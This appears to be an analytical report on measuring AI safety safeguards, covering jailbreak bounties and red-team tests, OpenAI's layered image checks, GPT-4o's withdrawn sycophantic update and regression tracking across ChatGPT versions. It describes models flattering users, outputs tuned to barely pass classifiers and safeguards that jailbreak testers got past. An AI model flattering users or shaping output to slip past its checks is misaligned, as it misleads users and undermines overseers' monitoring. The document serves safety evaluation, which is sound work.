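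Anthropic published more about blocked harmless requests than about missed harmful ones. Most of the evidence on missed requests comes from cybersecurity tests before the launch.

| Test | Model tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 410 attempts to exploit known browser flaws, with no effort to avoid the safeguards | Fable 5 | 407 flagged |
| Private bounty, 2,000 submissions | Fable 5 | No successful jailbreaks |
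| Public bounty, about 100,000 attempts | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| An outside partner's harmful questions, with and without 30 public jailbreaks | Fable 5 | No harmful answers |
| A few days of testing by the UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | Answers to single harmful questions, and sometimes several steps of a longer attack |

In the test on browser flaws, the safeguards missed three of 410 attempts, or 0.7%. But the attempts involved only 41 different flaws, and the safeguards took an average of 27 turns to flag an attempt, so the model had often done some work by then.

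The last two rows show that the result depends heavily on the attacker. Publicly known jailbreaks did not work on Fable 5, but the British institute's testers developed one that worked on single questions in only a few hours. They could not reliably complete long attacks in the time they had, and were still working on the method when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned against using the time it took to judge how robust the safeguards were, because it also had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

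All these tests predate the classifier that Anthropic added after the suspension and the looser biology classifier of August. They also don't show how much misuse by real customers the safeguards miss. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category for Fable 5.1, which is reassuring about the worst failures but doesn't show how often the safeguards miss misuse overall.

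Anthropic could run the old and new biology classifiers on the same conversations from the traffic it now keeps for 30 days, and have experts examine a sample of those that only the old one flagged. Most would presumably be questions about lab results and homework. The rest would show what the 85% reduction had let through, although the comparison would miss anything both classifiers had passed. Anthropic published no such comparison with the August update.

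## ChatGPT's image generator: layered checks measured from release to release

Anthropic published little about how much misuse of Fable 5 its safeguards missed. OpenAI has published more about ChatGPT's image generator, including how many forbidden images each of two checks caught and how many got past both. Outsiders can use these figures to work out how much a second check adds and how the checks' results change when the model itself becomes safer.

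### The order of the checks

In March 2025, OpenAI moved image generation in ChatGPT from DALL·E 3, a separate model, into GPT-4o, the chat model. The new generator could make photorealistic images, edit pictures that users uploaded and write legible text. Without safeguards, users could have used these abilities to alter photos of real people or create images with instructions for making weapons.

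OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes checks before and after the image is made. The company kept this arrangement in Images 2.0, released in April 2026. A request now goes through these steps:

1. A policy check reads the request and can refuse it.
2. A monitor checks all the text and images that go into the generator.
3. The generator makes the picture.
4. The monitor checks the finished picture before the user sees it.
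5. Later, automated systems and human reviewers look for continuing misuse, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts involved.

The monitor is a model trained to reason about written policies, much like the company's Safety Reasoner.

In the 2025 version, the chat model was the first check and could refuse to start the image generator. OpenAI tested the safeguards with and without these refusals, using attacks by human testers, attacks written by a model, and prompts meant to resemble real use.

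| Test | Unsafe output without chat refusals | Unsafe output with them | Allowed requests refused without them | Allowed requests refused with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Model-written attacks | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic prompts | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the human testers' prompts, chat refusals prevented about a third of the remaining unsafe outputs but more than doubled the refusals of allowed requests. On realistic prompts, they had little effect on either rate. Testers tend to write allowed requests that are close to the limit, so the first two rows probably overstate how often ordinary users were refused.

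At launch, OpenAI did not allow edits to realistic pictures of children, so it also built a classifier to detect them among the photos users uploaded for editing. On a test with 1,113 such pictures, the classifier caught 97%, or about 1,080. Only 80% of the pictures it flagged showed children, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 270 others. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, so some young-looking adults would have been unable to edit their own photos.

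OpenAI loosened its rules on depicting public figures to allow satire and educational uses. It had tried to stop DALL·E 3 from depicting them at all, which led to many refusals. GPT-4o could depict adult public figures unless they opted out, but OpenAI still prohibited some images of them, such as sexual ones.

The new generator also improved on DALL·E 3 in both the variety and the accuracy of the people it depicted, a balance that Google had embarrassingly failed to strike in 2024. When a prompt didn't specify what a person looked like, 67% of the people in the pictures appeared white, down from 90% with DALL·E 3. When history or the prompt's wording determined what people should look like, accuracy rose from 92% to 97%.

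### How much the second check adds

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports further training for the monitor, revised policies and more monitoring after the fact. It also reports several separate sets of tests for high-risk content involving minors. OpenAI was particularly concerned that more realistic pictures would make deepfakes more convincing.

OpenAI tested the safeguards with 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images. An automated grader graded each image ten times, and by consensus 685 images broke the policy. OpenAI then tested whether the prompt check and the image check would each have caught them.

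When the prompt check blocks a request in the live product, no image is generated, so nobody finds out whether the image check would also have caught it. Running both checks on every violating image shows how often both fail on the same one.

The image check caught 598 of the 685 images and missed 87, or 12.7%. The prompt check caught 529 and missed 156, or 22.8%. If the two failed independently, the number missed by both would be:

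685 × 0.127 × 0.228 ≈ 20

In fact, 27 images got past both checks. The prompt check caught 78% of the images that the image check caught, but only 69% of those that the image check missed. Some requests are apparently difficult for both. The evidence for this is moderate, since 27 or more images would get past both checks about 4% of the time even if the checks were independent.

Despite this overlap, the prompt check caught 60 of the 87 images that the image check missed, which cut the number shown to users by more than two thirds.

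The true number of misses could be higher, because the grader may make some of the same mistakes as the image check and count forbidden images as harmless. The grader labeled 2,427 images harmless, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of them the checks would have blocked. The 2025 addendum had included refusals of allowed requests, so readers could see the downside of the extra safety.

### Why a safer model leaves harder cases

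Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, which reasons and can search the web before generating an image. OpenAI trained this mode to respond to forbidden requests with safe images, which it calls safe completions. The mode produced so few violating images that OpenAI reran the prompts to collect enough of them.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
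| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Misses expected if the checks were independent | 20 | 56 |
| Forbidden images shown, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In thinking mode, the two checks failed almost independently: both missed the same image 58 times, against 56 expected if their failures were independent. Thinking mode made 70% fewer forbidden images per prompt than instant mode, but the share that reached users fell by only about 4% because each check caught a much smaller share of them.

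This could have happened without the checks getting worse. Suppose that, of 100 requests that would produce forbidden images, 70 are blunt and 30 are disguised. A prompt check that catches 95% of the blunt requests and 35% of the disguised ones catches 77 of the 100. If further training then teaches the model to turn 62 of the blunt requests into safe pictures, only 8 blunt requests and 30 disguised ones would still produce forbidden images. The same check catches about 18 of those 38, or 48%.

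These invented numbers come close to the real recall of the prompt check, 77% in instant mode and 48% in thinking mode. The bad requests that the model recognises and makes safe are probably the ones that the checks would have caught anyway. If the checks had still caught 96.1% in thinking mode, 18 forbidden images would have got through instead of 58. In this test, therefore, the overlap between the model's training and the checks mattered much more than the overlap between the two checks.

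A developer who refines the main model therefore can't assume that the classifier's recall will stay the same. The cases that remain after the refinement are also the most useful ones to label when the developer next retrains the classifier.

### Training a generator to avoid borderline cases

One possible response is to train the generator so that whatever it still produces is easy for the classifier to judge. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026; first circulated in 2025) tested this on language models.

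They started from a problem with ordinary refinement. A generator rewarded whenever its output passes the classifier can earn the reward with output that only just passes. Near the threshold, a small error changes the classifier's decision, so it blocks more harmless replies and lets through more harmful ones.

The argument compares showing a reply with blocking it. As the classifier's unsafe score rises, the value of showing the reply falls or stays the same, while the value of blocking it rises or stays the same. A well-chosen threshold is the score at which the two options are equally good. At any other score, one option is at least as good as either was at the threshold. The system is therefore least useful at the threshold, so the generator should avoid producing replies that score near it.

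Ball and Haupt turned this into a reward for training the generator:

*R* = *u* + |*t* − 0.5|

Here *u* is a reward model's score for helpfulness, and *t* is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is unsafe. The threshold is 0.5. A reply with *t* = 0.45 passes, but the second term adds only 0.05 to its score. The second term adds 0.45 for a reply with *t* = 0.05. It also adds 0.45 for a reply with *t* = 0.95, because the classifier can confidently block that reply.

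The researchers trained four models on 7,880 prompts, including jailbreaks, harmful questions and ordinary instructions, with Llama Guard 2 as the classifier. GPT-4.1 then scored the replies each complete system would show, counting a blocked reply as harmless but unhelpful.

| Model | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.27 | 0.17 | +0.13 |
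| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.19 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.07 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.14 | 0.03 | –0.05 |

Helpfulness scores before training were between 2.1 and 2.8, so most of the changes in the last column are small. The fall for the largest model was not statistically significant. On average, the method reduced harm without making the systems noticeably less helpful.

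Other versions of the reward were less successful. When the researchers removed the helpfulness score, the smallest model learned to refuse nearly everything, although the larger ones did well. They also tried rewarding more blatantly unsafe replies to unsafe prompts, expecting the classifier to catch them more easily. This made three of the four systems more harmful, because the models refused less and the classifier still missed some of the replies. Using smaller classifiers in training reduced harm but made the replies much less helpful.

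The method can also fail if the classifier is confidently wrong about some kind of harm, since the generator may then learn to produce more of it. Ball and Haupt didn't test what happens when a generator trained with one classifier is used with another, which matters for live products because their developers keep retraining their classifiers. They also didn't test image generators, so their results don't show that the method would have helped with the 58 images that got past both checks in Images 2.0.

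### Images 2.5 compared with Images 2.0

OpenAI released Images 2.5 on September 8, 2026, in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. It was better at editing uploaded pictures, and OpenAI added a check that evaluates the uploaded picture and the prompt together. An ordinary photo of a person and an instruction to change their clothing may each look harmless but together amount to a request for a sexual image. Anthropic had made a similar change when its classifiers began evaluating each reply together with the request.

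OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* compares both versions with Images 2.0 on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The table gives the share of prompts that led to the system showing such an image.

| Policy | Images 2.0 | 2.5 Sunburst | 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
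| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 1.51% | 1.13% | 1.13% |
| Political content | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| Abuse | 2.54% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |
| Other | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% |
| All prompts | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, including the overall fall of a third for Sunburst. The percentages seem to be based on very few images. For example, the figures for sexual content are consistent with four, one and two images out of 193, and the figure for extremism with one image out of 39.

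OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two versions using only the prompts on which one succeeds and the other fails. If there were 18 such prompts, the old version might fail on 12 and the new one on 6. If the versions were equally safe, each prompt would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would happen about 24% of the time. The new version might be safer, but this result wouldn't establish it. The same caution applies to the results for wrongdoing, where both new versions did slightly worse.

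There is stronger evidence that the pictures themselves improved. The share of prompts that led to a safe picture rose from 75.2% to 77.0% with Sunburst and 79.4% with Flare, and both increases were statistically significant. Sexual content relied much more on the safeguards, which blocked 89.1% of those prompts with Sunburst. Only 10.4% led to a safe picture, compared with 87.7% for hate. A weakness in the safeguards would therefore matter much more for sexual images.

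### Why Images 2.0 has two different scores

On its launch in April, Images 2.0 showed users 27 forbidden images for 3,112 prompts, or 0.87%. In the September comparison, its figure was 1.64%, almost twice as high. Two things differed:

| | April test | September test |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden images, caught or shown | 22.0% | 24.7% |
| Share of those that the checks caught | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| Forbidden images shown | 0.87% | 1.64% |

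The September figures in the first two rows assume that everything the checks blocked was really forbidden. The model seems to have produced slightly more forbidden images in the second test, and the checks caught fewer of them. OpenAI doesn't explain the change. Differences in the prompts, the grading or the safeguard settings could have caused it, so the higher figure doesn't show that Images 2.0 became less safe after launch. The 0.87% from April and Sunburst's 1.09% don't show that the new model is worse either, because only the versions tested together in September are comparable.

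Neither figure estimates how often real users see forbidden images, because that also depends on how many of them ask for such images. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people were making 4 billion images a week by November. If one request in 10,000 sought a forbidden image and 1.09% of those succeeded, about 4,400 would get through every week. At one request in a million, the number would be about 44.

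The success rate would also differ in real use. Many people who want a forbidden image ask for it bluntly, which makes them easier to stop than OpenAI's testers, but others keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 67% chance of getting at least one forbidden image. Repeated attempts aren't independent, though, and testing with a fixed list of prompts can't measure how users adapt to refusals. Account review can help catch people who keep trying.

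Images 2.6, released on November 4, added short looping animations (GIFs), so the output check may now have to judge sequences of pictures as well as single ones. Images 2.5 had come out two months earlier, less than five months after 2.0. With releases this frequent, the company would need to run each new model on the same prompts as the previous one to tell whether its safeguards are improving.

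### A biology policy for pictures

Images 2.0 could put dense, accurate text into a diagram, which created a risk that earlier image generators hardly posed. OpenAI tested it with prompts meant to produce images, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert reviewed the results and found a few accurate enough to potentially help.

OpenAI therefore adapted its biology policy for text to cover images, and had the monitor apply it to all of the generator's inputs and outputs. A classifier that reads only the user's words can't check instructions that the model adds to a picture. On 772 images that the policy covers, OpenAI found the monitor's recall and precision comparable to those of its text safeguards, but it gave no figures for either.

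For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted tests it had written for language models. The generator had to draw an image containing its reasoning and a final answer, and OpenAI graded only the answer. Neither version reached the level the company classes as high risk in biology or cybersecurity, but OpenAI kept the biology safeguards. This is sensible, because a test of whether a model can answer difficult questions doesn't measure how useful its diagrams would be to a novice.

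### A classifier for child sexual abuse images

OpenAI had relied on Thorn, the child safety nonprofit, to help detect sexual images of children. Hash matching identified known images among uploads, and Thorn's classifier checked both uploads and generated pictures for new ones. In November 2026, OpenAI released its own classifier, built with help from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The classifier also estimates whether an image is AI-generated. Other organisations can use it for free if they have a way to review flagged images and report them to the centre.

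Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images users had uploaded, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool and find about the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520, including about 100 abusive ones, and the share of correct flags would rise from 10% to about 19%. Reviewers would have 480 fewer images to check unnecessarily, but the classifier wouldn't find more abuse.

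Early partners reported results that are hard to compare because they measure different things. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images, which is a measure of precision. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but bans depend on a company's rules as well as on what the image shows. SafetyKit measured recall and found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations.

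OpenAI published a model card with the classifier's results for different groups of children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier caught only about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. If the test images are representative, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. The bias in DALL·E 2's filters was different, because they removed too many harmless images of women.

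ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. ROOST, which makes free online safety tools, worked with OpenAI to add the classifier to ROOST's review software. Camille François, who works at ROOST, is also one of the writers who praised the model card.

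Rodriguez and colleagues still have a good argument for publishing such results. Other makers of these classifiers don't publish model cards, so nobody can tell whether their products have smaller gaps. If only the developer that reports a problem is criticised, others have a reason not to report theirs. Rebecca Portnoff, who proposed sharing hashes of misused image models while at Thorn, now leads research at ROOST on the accuracy of these tools.

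ChatGPT also began showing warnings to users who try to find abuse material. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI removes the conversation, pauses the user's access for 24 hours and directs them to specialist help. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, a permanent ban or a report to the authorities. If the system wrongly flags someone, such as a survivor describing their own abuse, a pause is less serious than a ban, but that person would still lose the conversation and a day's access.

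## ChatGPT's language models: a withdrawn update, retraining and regressions

OpenAI has to retrain the model to change how ChatGPT talks to someone who is lonely, angry or ill, and in 2026 it did so every month or two. An update in April 2025 went so badly that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version showed what researchers call sycophancy. It praised poor ideas, agreed with users who were angry or full of doubt, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

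OpenAI published an explanation on May 2. In the last stage of training, it combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the weight of each signal affects the model's behaviour. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It concluded that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Other changes, such as fresher data and better use of memory, had each looked beneficial alone but may have worsened the problem together.

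A small extra signal can reverse the result. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply higher than a flattering one, but users prefer the flattering one, and their approval counts half as much as the main signal.

| Reply | Main signal | User approval | Main signal plus half of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.05 |

The main signal still favours candour and still has twice the weight, but training now rewards flattery.

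OpenAI's offline tests looked good because none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to launch it after a small live trial in which users seemed to like it. The trial was a poor test for sycophancy because it measured whether users liked the replies, and the new reward signal had trained the model to produce replies that users liked.

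By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the worst of the behavior, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, can block a launch even if they are hard to measure and the live trial looks good. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, let some users try updates early and give feedback, and announce even small updates along with their known faults. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

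### How approval becomes a training goal

OpenAI added the approval signal on purpose and could remove it, but user preferences can also enter training without anyone intending it. People publish the chatbot answers they like and discard the rest, and developers later train new models on web text that includes the published answers. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, show that this selection works like a reward.

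REINFORCE, a standard method of training with rewards, changes the model's weights as follows:

update = average of *R* × ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model answers prompt *x* with output *y*, the term with ∇ is the change in the weights that would make this output more likely, and *R* is the reward. Now suppose *R* is 1 for each output that users keep and 0 for each one they discard. The discarded outputs drop out of the average, leaving:

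update = (share of outputs kept) × (average of ∇ log π(*y* | *x*) over the kept outputs)

Ordinary fine-tuning on the kept outputs would compute the second factor. Fine-tuning on text that users selected therefore pushes the model in the same direction as rewarding it for whatever made them select the text. Corrêa and colleagues extend the proof to training sets that also contain outputs from earlier models.

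The effect can build up over several generations of models. Suppose 60% of a model's replies to a certain kind of question are flattering, and users are twice as likely to share a flattering reply as a candid one. Then 75% of the shared replies are flattering. If each new model learns the proportion found in the shared replies and users keep sharing in the same way, the flattering share of shared replies rises to 86% and then 92%. Real training mixes in much other text, so the drift would be slower.

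Corrêa and colleagues tested the mechanism on planning puzzles rather than flattery. They gave a model with 4 billion parameters 1,000 tasks in each of three puzzle domains, kept the shortest correct plan for each task it solved, and trained the next version on those plans. They repeated this for five generations. The last generation solved 196% more tasks than the original model in two of the domains and 401% more in the third, and it found longer plans than the original could.

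A program checked every solution behind these gains, so the hidden reward was for correct answers. People who click a button or share an answer often can't tell whether it is right, and they may reward confidence or agreement instead. The experiment shows that selection can strongly change a model within a few generations, but not how strongly users' choices have changed commercial models. Corrêa and colleagues warn that a hidden reward could work against safety training. Something similar had happened to GPT-4o, but OpenAI had added that signal itself and could quickly identify it.

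### Retraining for conversations about distress

For its next major repair, OpenAI turned to mental health experts. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update, released on October 3, 2025, that taught ChatGPT's default model to recognise signs of distress, respond with care and guide people towards help in the real world. More than 170 experts wrote ideal answers, rated replies from different versions of the model and helped OpenAI define a good reply.

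OpenAI reports that the update reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject. The largest fall was in responses that encouraged emotional reliance on the chatbot. In a post published with the addendum, the company estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users.

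A fall of 65% could mean a drop from 20% to 7% or from 0.2% to 0.07%. OpenAI's offline tests give a clearer baseline for difficult cases. On more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, 77% of replies from the August version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard, compared with 91% from the new version. The failure rate therefore fell from 23% to 9%, a cut of 61%.

An automated grader produced these scores using a standard that OpenAI had set. Experts who rated the same replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even with a score of 91%, some of the replies that passed were open to dispute. The tests also measured only what the model wrote. OpenAI did not report whether people who received the better replies were more likely to seek help, which would be much harder to find out.

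### Tests built from past failures

By 2026, OpenAI's models were getting nearly perfect scores on its older safety tests, so the company could no longer use them to tell whether an update had made anything better or worse. It replaced them with Production Benchmarks, which are difficult conversations based on production traffic, chosen because existing models did not yet handle them well. The score is the share of replies that do not break OpenAI's policies.

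OpenAI also simulates long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Another model plays a difficult user and responds to ChatGPT's replies, so an early mistake can lead to worse ones later. OpenAI grades every reply in these tests, but in its ordinary tests it grades only the last reply of each conversation.

A test built from past failures is good at detecting whether an old problem has come back, but it can make a model seem to have improved when it hasn't changed. Suppose a model fails on a prompt one time in five, and OpenAI adds the prompt to the test after one of those failures. If OpenAI ran the same model again, it would pass four times in five. The test also doesn't cover new kinds of failure that an update introduces, because nobody has seen them yet, and in April 2025 it didn't cover sycophancy.

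Nor do these scores measure the cost to legitimate users. A model that refused every request would break no policy and score 1.000.

### Five versions on the same tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an update on August 6, gives scores for five successive versions of ChatGPT's everyday model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant on May 5 and updated it later in May and again in June. GPT-5.6 Sol then replaced it for paying users.

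| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.934 | 0.957 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.997 |
| Hate | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.982 |
| Self-harm | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.934 |
| Gore | 0.812 | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Sexual content | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.872 | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.922 |
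| Simulated conversations: self-harm | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 |
| Simulated conversations: emotional reliance | 0.987 | 0.965 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.961 |

GPT-5.5 Instant's failure rate on gore was 40%, up from 19% for its predecessor. The May update, released within weeks of the launch, reversed most of this increase and greatly reduced failures on sexual content. The June update brought the largest gain in the simulated self-harm conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol then lost some of these gains.

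OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) marks that model's declines for gore and sexual content as statistically significant, but not its decline for sexual content involving minors. In August, OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the June update and found significant declines for gore, sexual content and simulated self-harm conversations. It reported no significance tests for the May and June updates themselves.

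Each version is compared only with the previous one, so several small declines can add up unnoticed. The scores for sexual content involving minors are consistent with a test of about 115 prompts. That would mean 20 failures for GPT-5.5 Instant at launch, one after the May update, seven after the June update and nine for GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase from seven to nine could easily be due to chance. But if the two versions were equally safe, a change from one to nine would happen by chance at most about 2% of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the comparison singles out the best score in the series as its starting point. Still, a developer could catch such drift by also comparing each new version with the best earlier one.

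### Why OpenAI launched with known regressions

OpenAI runs these tests on the model without ChatGPT's other safeguards. In both May and August, it responded to the decline on sexual content by citing an additional safeguard outside the model that is meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users. Further protections restrict sexual content and gore for users OpenAI believes may be under 18. OpenAI mentions no extra safeguard against gore for adults, so it apparently accepted that regression.

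Delaying the updates would also have delayed their benefits. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than the original GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts, including medical, legal and financial ones. On a test of tasks for clinicians, its score rose from 38.4 to 54.0 out of 100. For someone asking about a drug interaction, this improvement may matter more than a slightly higher chance of gory fiction.

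Relying on an outside check is reasonable if it catches the additional failures, but OpenAI reports no figures on whether it does. Suppose the model breaks the policy on sexual content in 3% of difficult conversations and the outside check misses a tenth of those, so 0.3% reach users. If an update raises the model's failure rate to 8.6%, the rate for users rises to 0.86%, unless the check also improves. That is an increase of 0.56 percentage points rather than 5.6, but the rate still nearly triples. OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT's image generator, which measured the model and its checks together, could have detected such a change.

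OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.5 Instant resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-5.3 Instant. It called these results "directional rather than definitive" because it was still changing the test and because both the model and the automated grader have to withstand every attack.

Some safeguards have moved from the system prompt into the model. OpenAI had used extra cautious instructions to stop earlier models from overwriting users' files when they worked as agents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July for the first release of that model family, explains that OpenAI trained this caution into GPT-5.6 instead so that the model could work more independently. Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites, but the two models did equally well when success required both finishing the task and leaving the user's data alone. OpenAI kept other rules in the prompt, such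 as when to ask the user to confirm a risky action, partly because it can update them quickly there.

### When live trials disagree with offline tests

In the simulated self-harm conversations, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policies rose from 3.3% with the June update to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI tested the new model with live users before the launch, it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. OpenAI launched the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate why the results differed.

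The simulated users may be so unlike real ones that the regression hardly matters in practice, or the live trial may have been unable to detect it. If 100 out of every million replies came from conversations as difficult as the simulated ones, a rise in failures from 3.3% to 9.9% would add about seven bad replies per million. In July, OpenAI had estimated that about 0.03% of GPT-5.5's replies broke its mental health policies, which is 300 per million. That count would vary by about 17 in either direction by chance, so seven more would be too few to detect.

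The trial was still a better check than the one for GPT-4o in 2025, because OpenAI looked for harmful replies as well as measuring user satisfaction. Live trials are most useful for finding common problems, while simulated conversations are most useful for finding rare and serious ones. When their results differ on suicide, the simulated result deserves considerable weight, because few people are affected and the harm can't be undone.

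OpenAI had described the same kind of disagreement in May. GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower, though not significantly, than GPT-5.3 Instant on emotional reliance in the simulations, but the live trial again found no increase in bad replies.

### Why GPT-5.5 Instant has two sets of scores

The scores that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Instant at its launch differ from those it gave the same model in August, sometimes by a lot.

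| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant, May card | GPT-5.3 Instant, August card | GPT-5.5 Instant, May card | GPT-5.5 Instant, August card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.904 | 1.000 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Self-harm | 0.884 | 0.846 | 0.878 | 0.844 |
| Gore | 0.867 | 0.812 | 0.703 | 0.604 |
| Sexual content | 0.857 | 0.888 | 0.806 | 0.836 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.845 | 0.872 | 0.810 | 0.829 |

OpenAI says that its policies, graders and test data change over time, that results vary from run to run, and that it tests the latest version of each older model. It doesn't say which of these caused the differences. The most likely cause is a change in the tests or the grading, because the two models' scores moved in the same direction in every row. Random variation would probably have moved them in opposite directions in some rows.

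The gap between the two models is often more stable than their scores. On sexual content, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.051 lower than the other model in May and 0.052 lower in August. On hate, however, a gap of 0.077 disappeared. OpenAI advises against comparing scores from different cards. GPT-5.5 Instant scored higher on hate than GPT-5.6 Sol when the two were tested together in August, but a comparison across cards would put GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead, at 0.982 to 0.827.

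### Forecasts from past conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* introduced a method for estimating, before a release, how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. Scores on difficult prompts don't measure this.

The method samples past conversations from users who allow OpenAI to learn from their data. OpenAI removes the old model's last reply from each one, has the new model write a replacement, and uses an automated grader to count the replacements that break a policy. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that real conversations give the model few clues that it is being tested, whereas artificial prompts can make it behave unusually well. After release, OpenAI can apply the same grader to live conversations and compare the result with its forecast.

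OpenAI predicted that the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have about the same overall rate of violations as GPT-5.5. It found two significant changes: disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged the absolute rate of sexual content low enough to launch. The increase would mean about 20,000 more violations per 100 million replies, before any other safeguard acted.

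On the difficult prompts, by contrast, the GPT-5.6 models had done about as well as earlier ones except on gore, where they did worse. A model can get worse on the hardest cases in a category without failing more often in ordinary use, or the reverse, so both kinds of test are needed.

To measure the method's accuracy, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and compared the result with what GPT-5.5 had written. The typical error was a factor of 1.2, so a true rate of 50 in 100,000 might appear as 42 or 60. Errors were larger for rarer violations. OpenAI also used a lenient significance test that would flag one in ten unchanged categories by chance, and did not correct for testing several categories.

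The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that in tests with GPT-5 models, OpenAI's prediction method was right 92% of the time about whether a problem would become more or less common. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 in the same way, because it had changed the method too much since making them.

The method has a weakness when used to test for sycophancy and emotional reliance. The new model writes only the last reply, so the earlier turns reflect the old model's behaviour. A model that slowly encourages a user to depend on it, or to believe something false, would do most of its damage over many turns, and the user's messages would change too. OpenAI needs the simulated conversations to study this, even though they are artificial.

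### Separate tests for teenagers

OpenAI trains its models to apply stricter rules when it believes a user is under 18. The models are not supposed to engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers or present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI first published separate scores for these rules in August 2026.

| Test for users under 18 | GPT-5.5 Instant | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
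|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 0.637 | 0.635 | 0.808 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 0.705 | 0.725 | 0.865 |
| Gore | 0.789 | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| Sexual content | 0.888 | 0.962 | 0.971 |
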